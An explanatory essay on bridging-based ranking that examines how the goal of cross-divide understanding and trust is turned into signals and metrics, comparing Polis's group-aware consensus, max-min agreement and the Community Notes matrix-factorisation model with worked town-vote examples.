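# Turning social goals such as bridging into formal measures: what the measures capture, what they miss, and how to use several

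## Bridging, and how a social goal becomes a number

Bridging, in writing about online platforms and public deliberation, means helping people on opposite sides of a divide to understand and trust one another. In bridging-based ranking, an algorithm orders posts, comments or proposals so that the ones likely to do this come first. An algorithm can only order things by a number, so its designer has to choose something countable to stand in for mutual understanding.

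Ovadya (2022), in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, compares engagement-based and bridging-based ranking on an imaginary platform with two parties, green and blue. Alice and Bob are green, Oscar and Wendy are blue, and all four have had the chance to react to the same four posts. The platform then ranks those posts for Igor, who is green. An engagement-based ranking puts first whatever Igor is most likely to click on, like, answer or keep watching. It estimates this from people who have behaved like him before, so the posts that Alice and Bob liked rise to the top, whatever Oscar and Wendy thought of them. The algorithm doesn't need to be given anyone's party, because members of the same party react alike and it can infer the groups from their likes. A bridging-based ranking can use the same reactions. It puts first the only post that both parties liked, although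 its author is not green, and puts last the post that most clearly splits them.

In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) reuse the example and warn that it simplifies both kinds of ranking. Actual feeds combine many kinds of behaviour and give each a weight. Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan con los* (2026) reports that, according to the technical documentation of X (formerly Twitter), the algorithm gives replies up to 27 times the weight of likes when it infers a user's interests. The article also describes research by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues on the feeds of 715 American users. They tended to like posts that matched the values they professed and to reply to posts that clashed with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the posts that the algorithm promoted had a slight negative correlation with users' values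 (−0.15), while the accounts they had chosen to follow had a positive one (0.30). The weight given to replies therefore seems to matter a good deal, although both correlations are modest and concern personal values, not party divides.

Academics disagree about whether engagement-based ranking makes whole societies more divided. Ovadya acknowledges this, attributes it partly to how little data platforms release, and assumes that the choice of ranking matters for division.

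### The goal, and three places where people pursue it

Ovadya and Thorburn define the bridging goal as "an increase in mutual understanding and trust across divides", with the purpose of "creating space for productive conflict, deliberation, or cooperation". The definition includes productive conflict, so a system that only led everyone to the same opinion would not meet it.

They then call a system bridging to the extent that it causes such an increase through what it brings to people's attention. Bridging is therefore a matter of degree. A feed with an adjustable weight on bridging against pure engagement could be strongly bridging at one setting and polarising at another. Whether a system is bridging also depends on its effects. The green-and-blue feed qualifies if the people who use it come to understand or trust the other party more, and likes from both parties on its top post are at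 best a clue to that.

Social media feeds are the most familiar place to attempt bridging. People also attempt it in online consultations, where a government or civic group puts a question to many people and software sorts the answers. Polis, an open-source consultation tool, lets participants write short statements and vote on one another's. Civic technologists in Taiwan used it to deliberate on how to regulate Uber and Airbnb. The oldest setting is a facilitated discussion in person. Ovadya and Thorburn have in mind mini-publics, which are groups of citizens chosen by lot to discuss a policy question. Ireland held one on abortion, and France held one on climate.

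There is always more to read or hear than anyone has time for, and feeds, consultation software and facilitators all determine what gets that time. Ovadya and Thorburn call anything that does this an attention allocator. Facilitators were practising bridging long before anyone built software for it, mostly without writing it down as a formula. *Bridging Systems* is partly an attempt to bring some of their skill to software.

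### From votes to a score

Turning a social goal into a number starts with data about how people respond. Platforms record likes, replies, shares and how long a user lingers on a post, and Polis records votes. A facilitator notices flared nostrils, a change in breathing or a hush. The design of the setting heavily affects what gets recorded. If a platform has a "like" button but no "disagree" button, its operators have to guess at disagreement from something else, such as angry replies.

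Designers use the data to build a relation model, a formal description of who agrees or disagrees with whom. The model may be a network, in which people are points and lines connect those who follow or befriend each other. It may also be a space, in which people with similar opinions are close together. Large platforms' recommender systems commonly learn a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

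Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Polis* how the software maps participants' opinions in just two dimensions. It keeps a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Few people vote on everything, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, and it drops anyone who has voted fewer than seven times. Principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which the rows differ most, then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map. Because of the filled-in averages, people who have voted rarely land near the middle of the map, as if they were moderates. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ the number that person voted on, so someone who has voted on 25 statements out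 of 100 moves twice as far out. A clustering algorithm then divides the map into between two and five opinion groups, choosing the number that separates them most cleanly.

These steps are reasonable, but each limits what any later score can measure. A score of agreement between groups won't reflect a divide that appears only in a third dimension or runs through the middle of a group.

A system can use the relation model to compute a signal, which is a number for a single item. Polis scores each statement by how far all the groups tend to agree with it. The green-and-blue feed scores each post by whether both parties liked it. Both are versions of diverse approval, which is the approval of one item by people who usually disagree. The arithmetic varies considerably between systems. Signals can also come from survey answers or from a classifier that detects qualities such as contempt or curiosity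 in the text of a post.

Ovadya and Thorburn distinguish signals in two ways. First, a signal may be observed or predicted. A post that went up a minute ago has no votes, so a feed must estimate what people would think of it. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a field experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether the average Republican and the average Democrat would both find a post valuable, interesting and engaging, so no Republican or Democrat needed to have seen it. Second, a signal is causal if there is evidence that showing people items with that signal increases understanding or trust, and heuristic if someone only believes that it does. Ovadya and Thorburn treat diverse approval as a heuristic signal, which researchers must still validate or show to be close enough to the goal.

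### State and change

A metric describes a whole system, while a signal describes one item. Ovadya and Thorburn distinguish relation metrics, which measure the state of relations in a population at one moment, from bridging metrics, which measure the improvement or deterioration in those relations associated with a particular system. If *R*(*t*) is a relation metric at time *t*, the corresponding bridging metric is its rate of change, d*R*/d*t*.

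The feeling thermometer is a survey question that asks people how warmly they feel towards each party on a scale from 0 to 100. If a platform's users give their own party 80 on average and the other party 30, the gap of 50 is a relation metric, and it indicates poor relations. If the gap is 48 six months later, relations are still poor, but the change of −2 is an improvement. A platform whose gap grew from 10 to 15 over the same months would have much better relations but a worse trend. Someone choosing between two feed designs needs to know the trend.

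The trend alone does not settle the matter either, because an election may have ended in those six months. The definition of bridging asks what the system caused, and Ovadya and Thorburn list it as an open problem how to build bridging metrics that support a causal reading. The usual remedy is a control group. Stray and colleagues assigned 9,386 people at random either to the platforms' ordinary ranking or to one of five alternatives, and compared the change in the two conditions:

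effect = (*R*after − *R*before) under the new ranking − (*R*after − *R*before) under the ordinary one.

On the thermometer gap, with all five alternatives taken together, this came to about −1.5 degrees.

### Where the numbers act

Signals and metrics steer a system at several levels, which Ovadya and Thorburn call the optimisation stack. The most visible level is ranking. A feed predicts several signals for each candidate post, combines them in a value model (in the simplest case, a weighted sum), and shows the posts with the highest scores. Bridging can be another term in the sum, alongside the chance of a click or a reply.

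Designers can also build a signal into the training of the models that make the predictions used in ranking. They write it into the loss function (which training minimises) or the reward function (which it maximises), and the trained model will then favour items with the property the signal measures, without an explicit rule.

The people who design a ranking system decide which outcomes to predict, what data to collect and how large the weights should be. They commonly decide by A/B test, in which they show two versions of the product to two random groups of users and choose the version that scores better on a metric. Ovadya gives the example of YouTube, which in 2012 changed its main business metric from the number of videos viewed to the time spent watching. Both metrics measure engagement, but engineers built a different recommender to increase watch time, and it encouraged creators to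 make longer videos.

That last effect belongs to a further level, the behaviour of everyone who wants attention. Ovadya emphasises this level most. Attention brings money, status and power, so a ranking formula influences which posts people write as well as which posts they see, and politicians and journalists adapt too. Some designers rely on this adaptation. Polis displays the statements that win agreement across groups, and participants can respond by writing variants that might win more. Adaptation can also make a measure less useful once people learn to raise the number without serving the goal, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

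One level can also hide mistakes at another. The simplest metric that Ovadya and Thorburn describe is a count of how often a signal occurs, such as the average number of times a week that a user takes part in an episode of diverse approval. If a platform ranks posts by diverse approval and then judges itself by such a count, the count will almost certainly go up. The increase would show that the ranking works as programmed, but not whether trust has changed.

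### The thesis

Ovadya and Thorburn write that when people turn an intuition into a formalism, often only a small part of the intuition survives, sometimes with serious harm to society. They do not try to capture all of bridging in their own formalism, since "no single formalism understandable by a human is likely to do so". They treat the verbal description of the goal as the final standard, and expect the best results from a broad set of metrics that address different aspects of it.

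This is a judgement by two people who know the field, and they word it as one ("common", "likely", "expect"). They offer no proof that a single formula must fail and no experiment in which several metrics beat one, and their open questions include what a reasonable single gold standard, a "GDP of bridging", would be. Their claim also does not rule out that a trained model with millions of parameters, which is a formalism no human can read, might capture more. The advice to use many numbers applies to metrics, which people can look at side by side. A ranked feed has to put one post above another, so it has to combine its signals into a single order.

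### A short history

Working systems existed before the vocabulary of bridging. YourView, an Australian forum for debating public issues, ran from about 2011 to 2014, and its founder, van Gelder (2016), recalls its use in Fairfax Media's coverage of the 2013 federal election as its high point. The forum aimed at collective wisdom and was an early attempt to turn a social goal into a number. *Cultivating Deliberation for Democracy* (van Gelder, 2012) lists the seven "epistemic virtues" its designers chose, among them open-mindedness, cogency and a willingness to change one's mind. The designers looked for signs of these virtues in what participants did on the site and how others responded, and combined the signs into a credibility score. The score appeared beside each username, and a higher score let a participant write more and gave their vote more weight in the collective result. Van Gelder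 admitted that the software's ability to detect the virtues was still rudimentary. Ovadya and Thorburn, describing the score a decade later, say that it mainly measured how much support a person's comments drew from people who disagreed with that person on the issue. That measure is much narrower than the list of virtues and much easier to compute.

Polis dates from 2012. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of methods for public participation, its creators built it in response to the communication problems of Iran's Green movement and Occupy Wall Street, and released the code as open source in 2016 after requests from Taiwan's government. The Computational Democracy Project, a non-profit, has continued the work since 2018.

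Twitter's Birdwatch made the idea widely known. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and a note is shown publicly only if raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful. When Ovadya published his report in May 2022, Birdwatch was a limited experiment, and he knew of no perfect public example of bridging-based ranking in use. Twitter later renamed Birdwatch Community Notes and expanded it, and Ovadya and Thorburn credit it with speeding up adoption of the approach.

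The 2022 report had used "bridging metrics" for measures of both the extent of division and the effect of recommendations on it. Their 2023 paper calls the first kind "relation metrics" and keeps "bridging metrics" for the second. The 2022 report had also described bridging-based ranking mostly through its leading example, content that draws positive reactions from diverse audiences. The 2023 paper treats this as one of several heuristics and distinguishes it from the goal.

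Newer systems often score the text of a post without waiting for votes. MySky, an optional feed on the social network Bluesky, weighs whether a post appears constructive. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed*, from the newsletter Tech and Social Cohesion (2026), reports that more than 60,000 people were using MySky by the end of August 2026 and explains that an angry or impolite post can still count as constructive.

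## Stating the goal in words before measuring it

Before anyone can decide whether an angry post is constructive, they have to settle what "constructive" means. Social scientists treat this as a separate step from building the measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) recommend the same separation in *Position*, a paper on evaluating AI systems, and describe four levels. The background concept is everything people associate with a word. The systematised concept is an explicit definition and an account of the observable things the concept causes or consists of. Measurement instruments are the procedures that produce numbers, such as a classifier or a set of instructions for human raters, and the measurements are those numbers.

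Their example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every way of demeaning it. To narrow it, a researcher might choose a few groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and list the linguistic patterns that demean them, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. The researcher can then score a text by counting how many times these patterns appear in it. A colleague who knows nothing about machine learning can read the list and object that it leaves out slurs. If the researcher had gone straight to training a classifier, that gap would have been much harder for the colleague to notice.

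### The parts of the bridging goal

Ovadya and Thorburn define bridging explicitly in words, but their definition does not connect "mutual understanding and trust" to anything observable. Splitting the definition into four parts brings it closer to what can be observed. The cases below again use the green and blue parties.

| Part of the goal | What an increase could look like | What someone could mistake for it |
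|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs about the other side | Greens' guess at how many blues hold an extreme view moves closer to the true share | Greens think better of blues because they have a flattering but false picture of them |
| Trust | Blues expect a green official to keep a promise | Blues have stopped dealing with greens, so nobody breaks a promise |
| Willingness to cooperate | Members of both parties volunteer for the same flood committee | An employer sends them to the committee |
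| Room for disagreement | People state an unpopular view in front of opponents and stay in the conversation | People keep quiet, and the discussion looks calm |

Other people might split the goal differently. "Accurate beliefs" is a narrow reading of "understanding", since a green could know exactly how many blues oppose a new tax without knowing why. The word "mutual" also applies to every row, so if greens come to understand blues better but blues learn nothing about greens, the goal is only half met.

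The definition excludes three things that people often confuse with bridging. The first is agreement, because if every blue adopted the green position on taxes, nobody would have learnt to live with an opponent. The second is the end of conflict. Ovadya and Thorburn draw on conflict transformation, an idea from peacebuilding that aims to improve how people conduct a dispute without interfering with its substance. The third is showing people more content from the other side. This changes what people see, but in research that Ovadya and Thorburn cite, it made relations worse.

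Each exclusion rules out a measure that would be easy to build. A designer who hadn't first stated the goal in words might have measured how far opinions converge, how often users argue, or what share of a green user's feed comes from blue users. All three measures could improve without any change in trust.

### Several parts, one number

Suppose a feed shows greens accurate polling on what blues think about immigration, and blues turn out to have harsher views than greens had assumed. The accuracy of the greens' beliefs rises by 10 points on some scale, and their trust falls by 10. With equal weights the total change is 0, the same as for a feed that had no effect. If accuracy counts double, the total is +10, and if trust counts double, it is −10. Parts of the goal also move in opposite directions in real surveys.

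In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach use "construct" for something of theoretical interest that nobody can observe directly, such as trust, and "operationalisation" for the way a researcher connects it to observable data. An operationalisation can fail to match its construct, and Jacobs and Wallach describe several ways to check. One is content validity, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, summarises as whether the operationalisation captures all relevant aspects of the construct. A bridging score that covers only trust fails this check, though four separate scores might pass it.

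The difficulty therefore comes specifically from the single total, because readers can't work out from a sum what happened to each part. Designers can still measure the parts and publish them side by side, although readers may look only at the total. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) recounts what the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found about the Human Development Index, the United Nations' ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind the index published a long report with the ranking, explaining that quality of life has many dimensions and that the index grossly oversimplifies it. People largely ignored the report, and governments became very keen to improve their rank, even though no concrete reward depended on it.

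### Borderline cases and changing settings

Two neighbours from opposite parties stop discussing politics and start lending each other tools again. They may trust each other more, or they may only have agreed to avoid the subject. Sensible people could disagree about whether this counts as bridging, but a formula for bridging has to produce a single result.

Lawmakers often face this problem. Nguyen's essay *The Limits of Data*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the examples of the 0.08% blood-alcohol limit for driving and the voting age of 18. Some drivers are impaired below the limit and others are not impaired above it, and some 17-year-olds are more mature than some adults. The rules remain in use because anyone who applies them gets roughly the same result. A bridging designer can also draw a line, use a scale instead, or ask many raters and record how they split. The measure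 will misjudge some cases near the boundary, but verbal definitions have unclear boundaries too, and the objection is fairly weak unless the errors are numerous or all in the same direction.

W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, described a kind of vagueness that is harder to remove. He called some concepts "open", meaning that circumstances can change what counts as a good instance in ways nobody can predict. A correct use of such a concept today "affords no sure guide" to the next correct use. Art is one of his examples, because no one can say in advance which new development will turn out to have artistic worth. Bridging looks open too. Designers of consultation tools now have reason to ask whether a statement counts as common ground if a language model drafted it to please every group, which the designers of Polis had no reason to ask when it appeared in 2012. Designers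 can revise a formula when such cases arise, so an open concept can still be measured, though the work is hard to finish.

Meaning also depends on the setting. In a village quarrel about parking, "let's put this behind us" may be a peace offering, but if a militia's spokesman says it to the families of people the militia killed, it is more likely an insult. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that audience size matters too, since a post might be bridging when one person sees it but not when ten million do. For reasons like these, Wallach and colleagues argue that researchers must re-examine an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context.

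A designer can respond by adding context to the formula, with one rule for parking disputes and another for the aftermath of a war. But someone has to think of each relevant difference beforehand, and every addition makes the formula longer. In his Issues in Science and Technology essay, Nguyen reports the historian Lorraine Daston's argument that explicit, mechanical rules work well only when contexts don't change much. This is good evidence against a short formula meant to work everywhere, but much weaker evidence against a long one, or against a trained model, which can take in a lot of context.

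### Causes and correlations

Whether a system is bridging depends on what it causes, but most of the data that platforms hold show only what goes with what.

Suppose that users who like posts from the other party rate that party at 60 degrees on the feeling thermometer, and that all other users rate it at 40. The posts may have warmed people by 20 degrees, or they may have changed nothing, and people who already felt warm were more inclined to like them. A table of likes and ratings from a single day would look the same in both cases, so no formula can recover the effect of the posts from that table.

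This is strictly impossible, but the limit comes from the data rather than from formulas as such. With a control group, the platform could tell the explanations apart. The remaining difficulty is practical, because an experiment gives an average effect over many people and several weeks, while a feed has to score one new post for one person in a fraction of a second. The designer has to assume that a signal that accompanied a causal effect in past experiments will do so again for new posts and different users, and has to check that assumption regularly.

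### Value judgements

Data could not have determined the weights in the immigration example, because whether ten points of accuracy are worth ten points of trust depends on what one cares about.

Gallie explored this situation with an imaginary championship in a game something like skittles. One team relies on the speed of its bowling, another on direction, and others on swerve or spin. There are no points or official judges, and the champion is the team that has "played the game best". Every team follows the same admired model of play from the past, and each can cite facts about that model to support its own style. Each team's supporters try to win others over to their team and its standard of good play. Gallie saw no general principle for choosing between the teams, and thought a quantitative system would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to run.

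He believed democracy works in much the same way. For some people it means mainly that a majority can choose and remove governments. Others think it matters most that all citizens have an equal chance to reach leadership positions, or that citizens participate continuously in political life. Most people would recognise all of these as features of democracy but disagree about their order of importance.

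Gallie called such concepts essentially contested. Under his conditions, the concept has to describe a valued achievement that is open in the sense above and complex enough that people can rank its parts differently when describing it. Bridging meets these conditions fairly well. Gallie also required that users know others contest their use of the concept, and that all of them appeal to a common model. Bridging meets these two conditions less clearly, because it is a fairly new term with one widely cited definition. Some of the words in that definition, such as "productive conflict", fit Gallie's conditions better. Strikers may regard a strike as productive conflict while their employer regards it as destructive, and each can probably produce evidence.

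If Gallie is right, nobody will find a formula for bridging whose weights every party to the dispute has to accept. But he gives no reason why a designer cannot write a formula for one particular ranking of the parts. That formula would openly contain a value judgement, so people who disagree would know what to argue about.

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova deals with a similar problem in measuring well-being, where anyone who builds an index has to take a view on what a good life includes. She and Mark Fabian want to add political legitimacy "as an additional layer of security" to the usual scientific checks on a measure. *We Should Not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* (2025) criticises this and related proposals, which all use some procedure to align the value-laden choices in a measure with the values of the people concerned. It identifies their assumption that the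 empirical constraints on measurement are loose enough to allow this.

For bridging, that assumption could easily fail. Users might want a single trust score that covers neighbours, officials and newspapers. If people's answers about the three were unrelated, the combined score would be meaningless even if users had voted for it. Consulting people about the weights is still worthwhile, because otherwise engineers or managers would choose them unnoticed. Nguyen gives the example of algorithms that predict "student success". Administrators set the target, so success came to mean graduation and drop-out rates rather than students' mental health or social lives.

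### What numbers lose when they travel

Nguyen once asked researchers who were training an AI system to make "good art" how they had defined that term. They had used Netflix data on hours of engagement. When he objected that people can spend hours on something merely addictive, they replied that they would gladly use a better large dataset if he could show them one. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone will ever be able to show them one.

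His explanation, in the Issues in Science and Technology essay, starts from the point that institutions want numbers that strangers in different places can collect, compare and add up. As a teacher, he gives each student's essay a letter grade and paragraphs of comments adapted to what the student is trying to do. A distant admissions office can use only the grade. Land measurement has a similar history. A "hide" was the amount of land needed to support an average family, so an assessor had to know the soil, the fish in the rivers and the deer in the woods. Central bureaucracies preferred the acre, which requires none of this knowledge.

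A facilitator's notes on a town meeting might record that a farmer and a councillor, who had not spoken since a dispute over a reservoir, left the hall together. A survey might record that average trust rose from 3.8 to 4.1. Researchers comparing fifty towns can use only the survey result. The categories that make such comparisons possible also reflect someone's interests. Nguyen takes an example from Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who study classification systems. The international system for recording causes of death has separate entries for falls from a bed, a chair, a wheelchair and a commode, but puts nearly all falls in the countryside under "other". A bridging metric designed around two American parties would have no category for a divide between herders and farmers.

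Here Nguyen's argument comes close to showing that capture is impossible for at least one type of measure. If anyone anywhere must be able to compute a number the same way, the number can't depend on what only local people know. The residents of one town could devise their own measure that used such knowledge, but they would then have to give up comparing their town with the other forty-nine.

Nguyen is equally concerned about how a metric changes the people who use it. He defines value capture as what happens when someone with rich or still-developing values encounters a simplified version of them, often from an institution, and lets that version dominate their decisions without adapting it. For example, his relative's friends bought Fitbits, which count steps, and then turned down the opera on holiday because it involved too little walking. In a less obvious form, which he calls application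 capture, people still describe their values in the old words but judge every practical case by the metric. A product team could still say it works for mutual trust while choosing each new version of a feed by its diverse-approval score.

He contrasts this with using a proxy in a controlled way. A person who wants to be healthier can count steps for a few months, then consider whether they feel better and keep, change or drop the target. A bridging team can review its scores in the same way, but only if it still has the goal stated in words to compare them with.

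### What measurement can add

The case for formalisation is stronger than these difficulties suggest, because even imperfect measures can help clarify a concept, as they did for temperature. People once judged temperature only by their senses, which can mislead. A cellar, for example, feels warm in winter and cool in summer although its temperature hardly changes. Early thermometers were flawed too. Mercury and alcohol instruments that matched at two fixed points gave different readings in between. Investigators compared them and built better ones, and in the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the theory of heat to define a scale that did not depend on any particular liquid. By then scientists had a more precise idea of temperature than anyone had started with. They could not have made this progress if they had insisted on a perfect definition before building the first thermometer.

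Inflation was also a loose idea before statisticians began to track the cost of a fixed basket of goods. Pensioners and students buy different things, so prices rise at different rates for them. Statistical offices publish more than one index, and few people see these differences as a reason to stop measuring inflation.

Measurement has already sharpened the idea of bridging in one respect. Researchers who measured people's attitudes before and after they saw more of the other side gave designers a reason to doubt the natural assumption that such exposure leads to understanding. Intuition alone might not have done so. Even Nguyen gives scores some credit. *What's Lost When We Trade Play For Metrics And Optimization*, an excerpt from his book *The Score* (2026), describes how he spoiled his rock climbing by chasing difficulty grades, until a friend told him to savour the movement. He adds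 that he would never have discovered the joy of moving well without the scoring system, because it made him pay attention to his body. He also grants that qualitative judgement has its own faults, such as personal bias and, where local experts have power, corruption.

Inflation is a better guide than temperature to what will happen with bridging. Gallie contrasts contested concepts with rival scientific hypotheses, for which there are accepted methods of deciding and usually, in the end, a "definite or judicial knock-out". Nobody in the disputes over thermometers had to decide how much heat was worth compared with something else. With inflation, economists can calculate the cost of any basket of goods precisely, but someone still has to choose the basket, and the usual result has been several indices for several purposes. This precedent supports measuring bridging soon, but it gives little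 reason to expect a single formula that could replace the verbal goal.

### Objections to the goal itself

Some critics think bridging is the wrong goal, even if it can be measured well. Many people would refuse to promote trust between a persecuted minority and a movement that denies its rights. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that there may be divides that no one should try to bridge, but leave open how to recognise them. It helps somewhat to separate accurate beliefs from trust. Accurate beliefs about a hostile movement are useful even to the people it threatens. Trusting people who intend harm is a mistake, so a careful statement of the goal would include trust only where the other side deserves it. Thermometer questions don't record whether it does.

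Ovadya and Thorburn also argue that critics should compare bridging with what platforms already do. Ranking by engagement influences conflict too, and hardly anyone scrutinised that choice beforehand. This is a fair answer to people who object to any interference, but not to those who accept that platforms must rank posts somehow and would prefer a different goal, such as accurate information.

Another objection is that destructive conflict can drive social change. Sit-ins against racial segregation deliberately disrupted business and angered many people. Defenders of bridging can reply that their definition allows for productive conflict. But people often disagree at the time about which kind of conflict they are in, and may change their minds decades later. The reply works reasonably well for the goal as stated in words. It works badly for diverse approval, the most common measure of bridging,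 because a protest that outrages half its audience gets a low score whatever it eventually achieves.

Two sides can also unite around a shared prejudice. Imagine a platform with 480 greens, 480 blues and 40 members of a small minority who belong to neither party. If 80% of greens and 80% of blues like a post that mocks the minority, the post scores very well on diverse approval, and 768 of the 1,000 users approve of it even if the whole minority objects. Ovadya and Thorburn suggest that designers may need to add constraints on which kinds of bridging to encourage. One constraint would be to require the minority's approval too. The designer would then have to decide which groups' approval to require, since an algorithm that looks for large clusters of voters may miss 40 people. The post does badly against the goal as worded, whichever groups the measure counts, because it widens the divide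 between the minority and everyone else.

Bridging may also burden some groups more than others. Members of some groups risk punishment from their own side for talking to outsiders, and some groups already do most of the explaining. A rise in average understanding could come almost entirely from these groups' efforts. Finally, some divisions have material causes, such as violence, poverty or past injustice. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that their approach, which works through what people pay attention to, does not address these causes. Tenants and landlords who come to understand each other better may still have good reason to disagree about the rent.

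## Writing the formula: measures of approval across a divide

Designers who need a number for bridging mostly use diverse approval. They can compute it from votes alone, and votes are easy to collect. But when two sides approve of something to different degrees, "approved by both sides" can mean several things, and the formulas in use give different results.

In an invented example, a town has 300 greens and 200 blues, and all 500 vote for or against three statements about the high street.

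| | Statement | Greens who agree | Blues who agree | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Close the street to cars | 98% | 45% | 76.8% |
| S2 | Close it on Sundays for a trial year | 70% | 65% | 68.0% |
| S3 | Keep free parking for delivery vans | 60% | 98% | 75.2% |

Under a simple count, S1 wins with 384 votes out of 500, although most blues voted against it. Community Notes once used a similar rule. Until February 2022, a note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its raters marked it helpful, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). S1 would miss that threshold in this town, but it would pass in a town where greens made up 74% of voters, even if no blues changed their minds.

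### The lowest rate across groups

The simplest remedy is to give each statement the agreement rate of the group that likes it least. If *a*(*s*, *G*) is the share of group *G* that agrees with statement *s*, the score is

*a*min(*s*) = the smallest *a*(*s*, *G*) over all groups *G*.

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, call this max-min agreement because it picks the statement with the highest minimum. Organisers have used it on Remesh, a platform for large online dialogues. In the town, S1 scores 0.45, S2 0.65 and S3 0.60, so S2, the Sunday trial, wins.

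The idea resembles John Rawls's argument that a society should arrange its inequalities so that the worst-off benefit most. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) relates one of its own measures of group representation to this max-min principle. Under this rule, extra support from any group other than the least satisfied one does not raise the score. Between S2 and S3, the proposal loses 30 greens and gains 66 blues, yet the score falls because the lowest rate drops from 65% to 60%.

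Max-min also becomes fragile when there are many groups. Suppose that 70% of people in each of 20 groups would agree with a statement, and that ten people from each group vote on it. The chance that at least one group shows agreement of 50% or less is about 96%, purely because of who happened to vote. The statement would then score 0.5 at best. Konya and colleagues met a similar problem in dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. If they took the minimum over divisions by age, gender, religiosity and so on, they risked rejecting a statement that bridged the main divide just because their software had predicted, perhaps wrongly, that one subgroup would dislike it.

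### The Polis product

Polis multiplies the groups' agreement rates together. Small and colleagues call the result group-aware consensus. They first estimate the probability that a member of group *g* agrees with comment *c*:

*P*(*g*, *c*) = (1 + number of agree votes in *g*) / (2 + number of votes in *g*)

and then multiply these estimates over all the groups:

*C*(*c*) = *P*(*g*₁, *c*) × *P*(*g*₂, *c*) × …

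For S3, 180 of the 300 greens and 196 of the 200 blues agree. The estimates are 181/302 = 0.599 and 197/202 = 0.975, and their product is 0.58. S3 now wins, even though 120 greens voted against it. The moderate S2 scores 0.45, only slightly more than the divisive S1 at 0.44.

The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimates when there are few votes. If only one person in each group has seen a comment and both liked it, the comment would get a perfect score of 1 without smoothing. Smoothing makes each group's estimate 2/3 and the product 0.44, the same as S1 gets from 500 votes. A comment with no votes starts at ½ × ½ = 0.25. Smoothing prevents extreme scores, but a reader still can't tell whether a middling score reflects a real split or a lack of data. A pass also counts as a vote in the denominator, so it lowers a comment's score as much as a disagreement does.

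Apart from the smoothing, the product is the probability that a green and a blue, each picked at random, both agree. The town has 300 × 200 = 60,000 possible green-blue pairs. Both people support S3 in 35,280 of them, and both support S2 in 27,300.

*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for a fixed number of approvers, the product of the groups' approval rates is highest when equal numbers in each group approve, while the minimum is highest when equal proportions do. Suppose 60 people approve of a comment in a population split into groups of 70 and 30. If 60% of each group approves, the product is 0.36. If 30 people from each group approve, the rates are 43% and 100% and the product is 0.43, the highest value that 60 approvers can produce. This explains S3's success, since it has nearly equal numbers of green and blue supporters (180 and 196),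 although the two groups approve at very different rates.

The makers of Polis wanted to prevent a "tyranny of the majority". The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that even one small group, united against a comment, can prevent a high score. For example, with five groups, a comment that four groups support unanimously and one supports at 10% scores 0.10 before smoothing, whereas a comment with 70% support in every group scores 0.17. Because the measure multiplies the groups' levels of support, scores from different consultations aren't comparable. Support of 70% in every group gives 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five, so a consultation in which the software finds more groups will seem to have less consensus.

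### The Community Notes model

Community Notes doesn't sort its raters into groups to compute this score. Its algorithm places every rater and every note on a line, using only the ratings, so that people who judge the same notes alike end up close together. The method is matrix factorisation, which explains a large table of ratings by a few hidden numbers for each rater and each note. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, set out the formula for the rating that rater *u* is likely to give note *n*:

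predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The global mean *μ* is the general level of ratings on the platform. The rater intercept *i*ᵤ is higher for people who rate most notes favourably. The note intercept *i*ₙ is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint. The factors *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on the line, with zero as the neutral point. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it. A computer starts with neutral or random values for all these terms and adjusts them until the predictions are close to the actual ratings.

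Ordinary recommender systems use the same equation to find items that suit a person's position, but Community Notes uses it to separate out the effect of position. The term *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ accounts for the ratings that people gave because a note favours their side, and *i*ₙ measures the note's remaining approval.

A simplified version works on the town by hand. Put all greens at +1 and all blues at −1, and ignore differences in generosity. Each statement then has two unknowns, its appeal (*μ* + *i*ₙ) and its factor. For S1,

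appeal + factor = 0.98 and appeal − factor = 0.45,

so its appeal is 0.715 and its factor 0.265. The other two statements have appeals of 0.675 (S2) and 0.79 (S3), with factors of 0.025 and −0.19. S3 wins again, but S1 now beats S2 clearly. In this version, the appeal is simply the midpoint between the two groups' rates, so great popularity on one side can make up for majority opposition on the other.

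The full model may not reproduce this result, because it also estimates where people stand. If the blues were at −0.5 and the greens still at +1, S1's appeal would fall to 0.627 and S2's would be 0.667, so their order would reverse. The ratings alone can't determine where the neutral point lies, because shifting every rater the same distance along the line and adjusting each note's intercept to match leaves every predicted rating unchanged.

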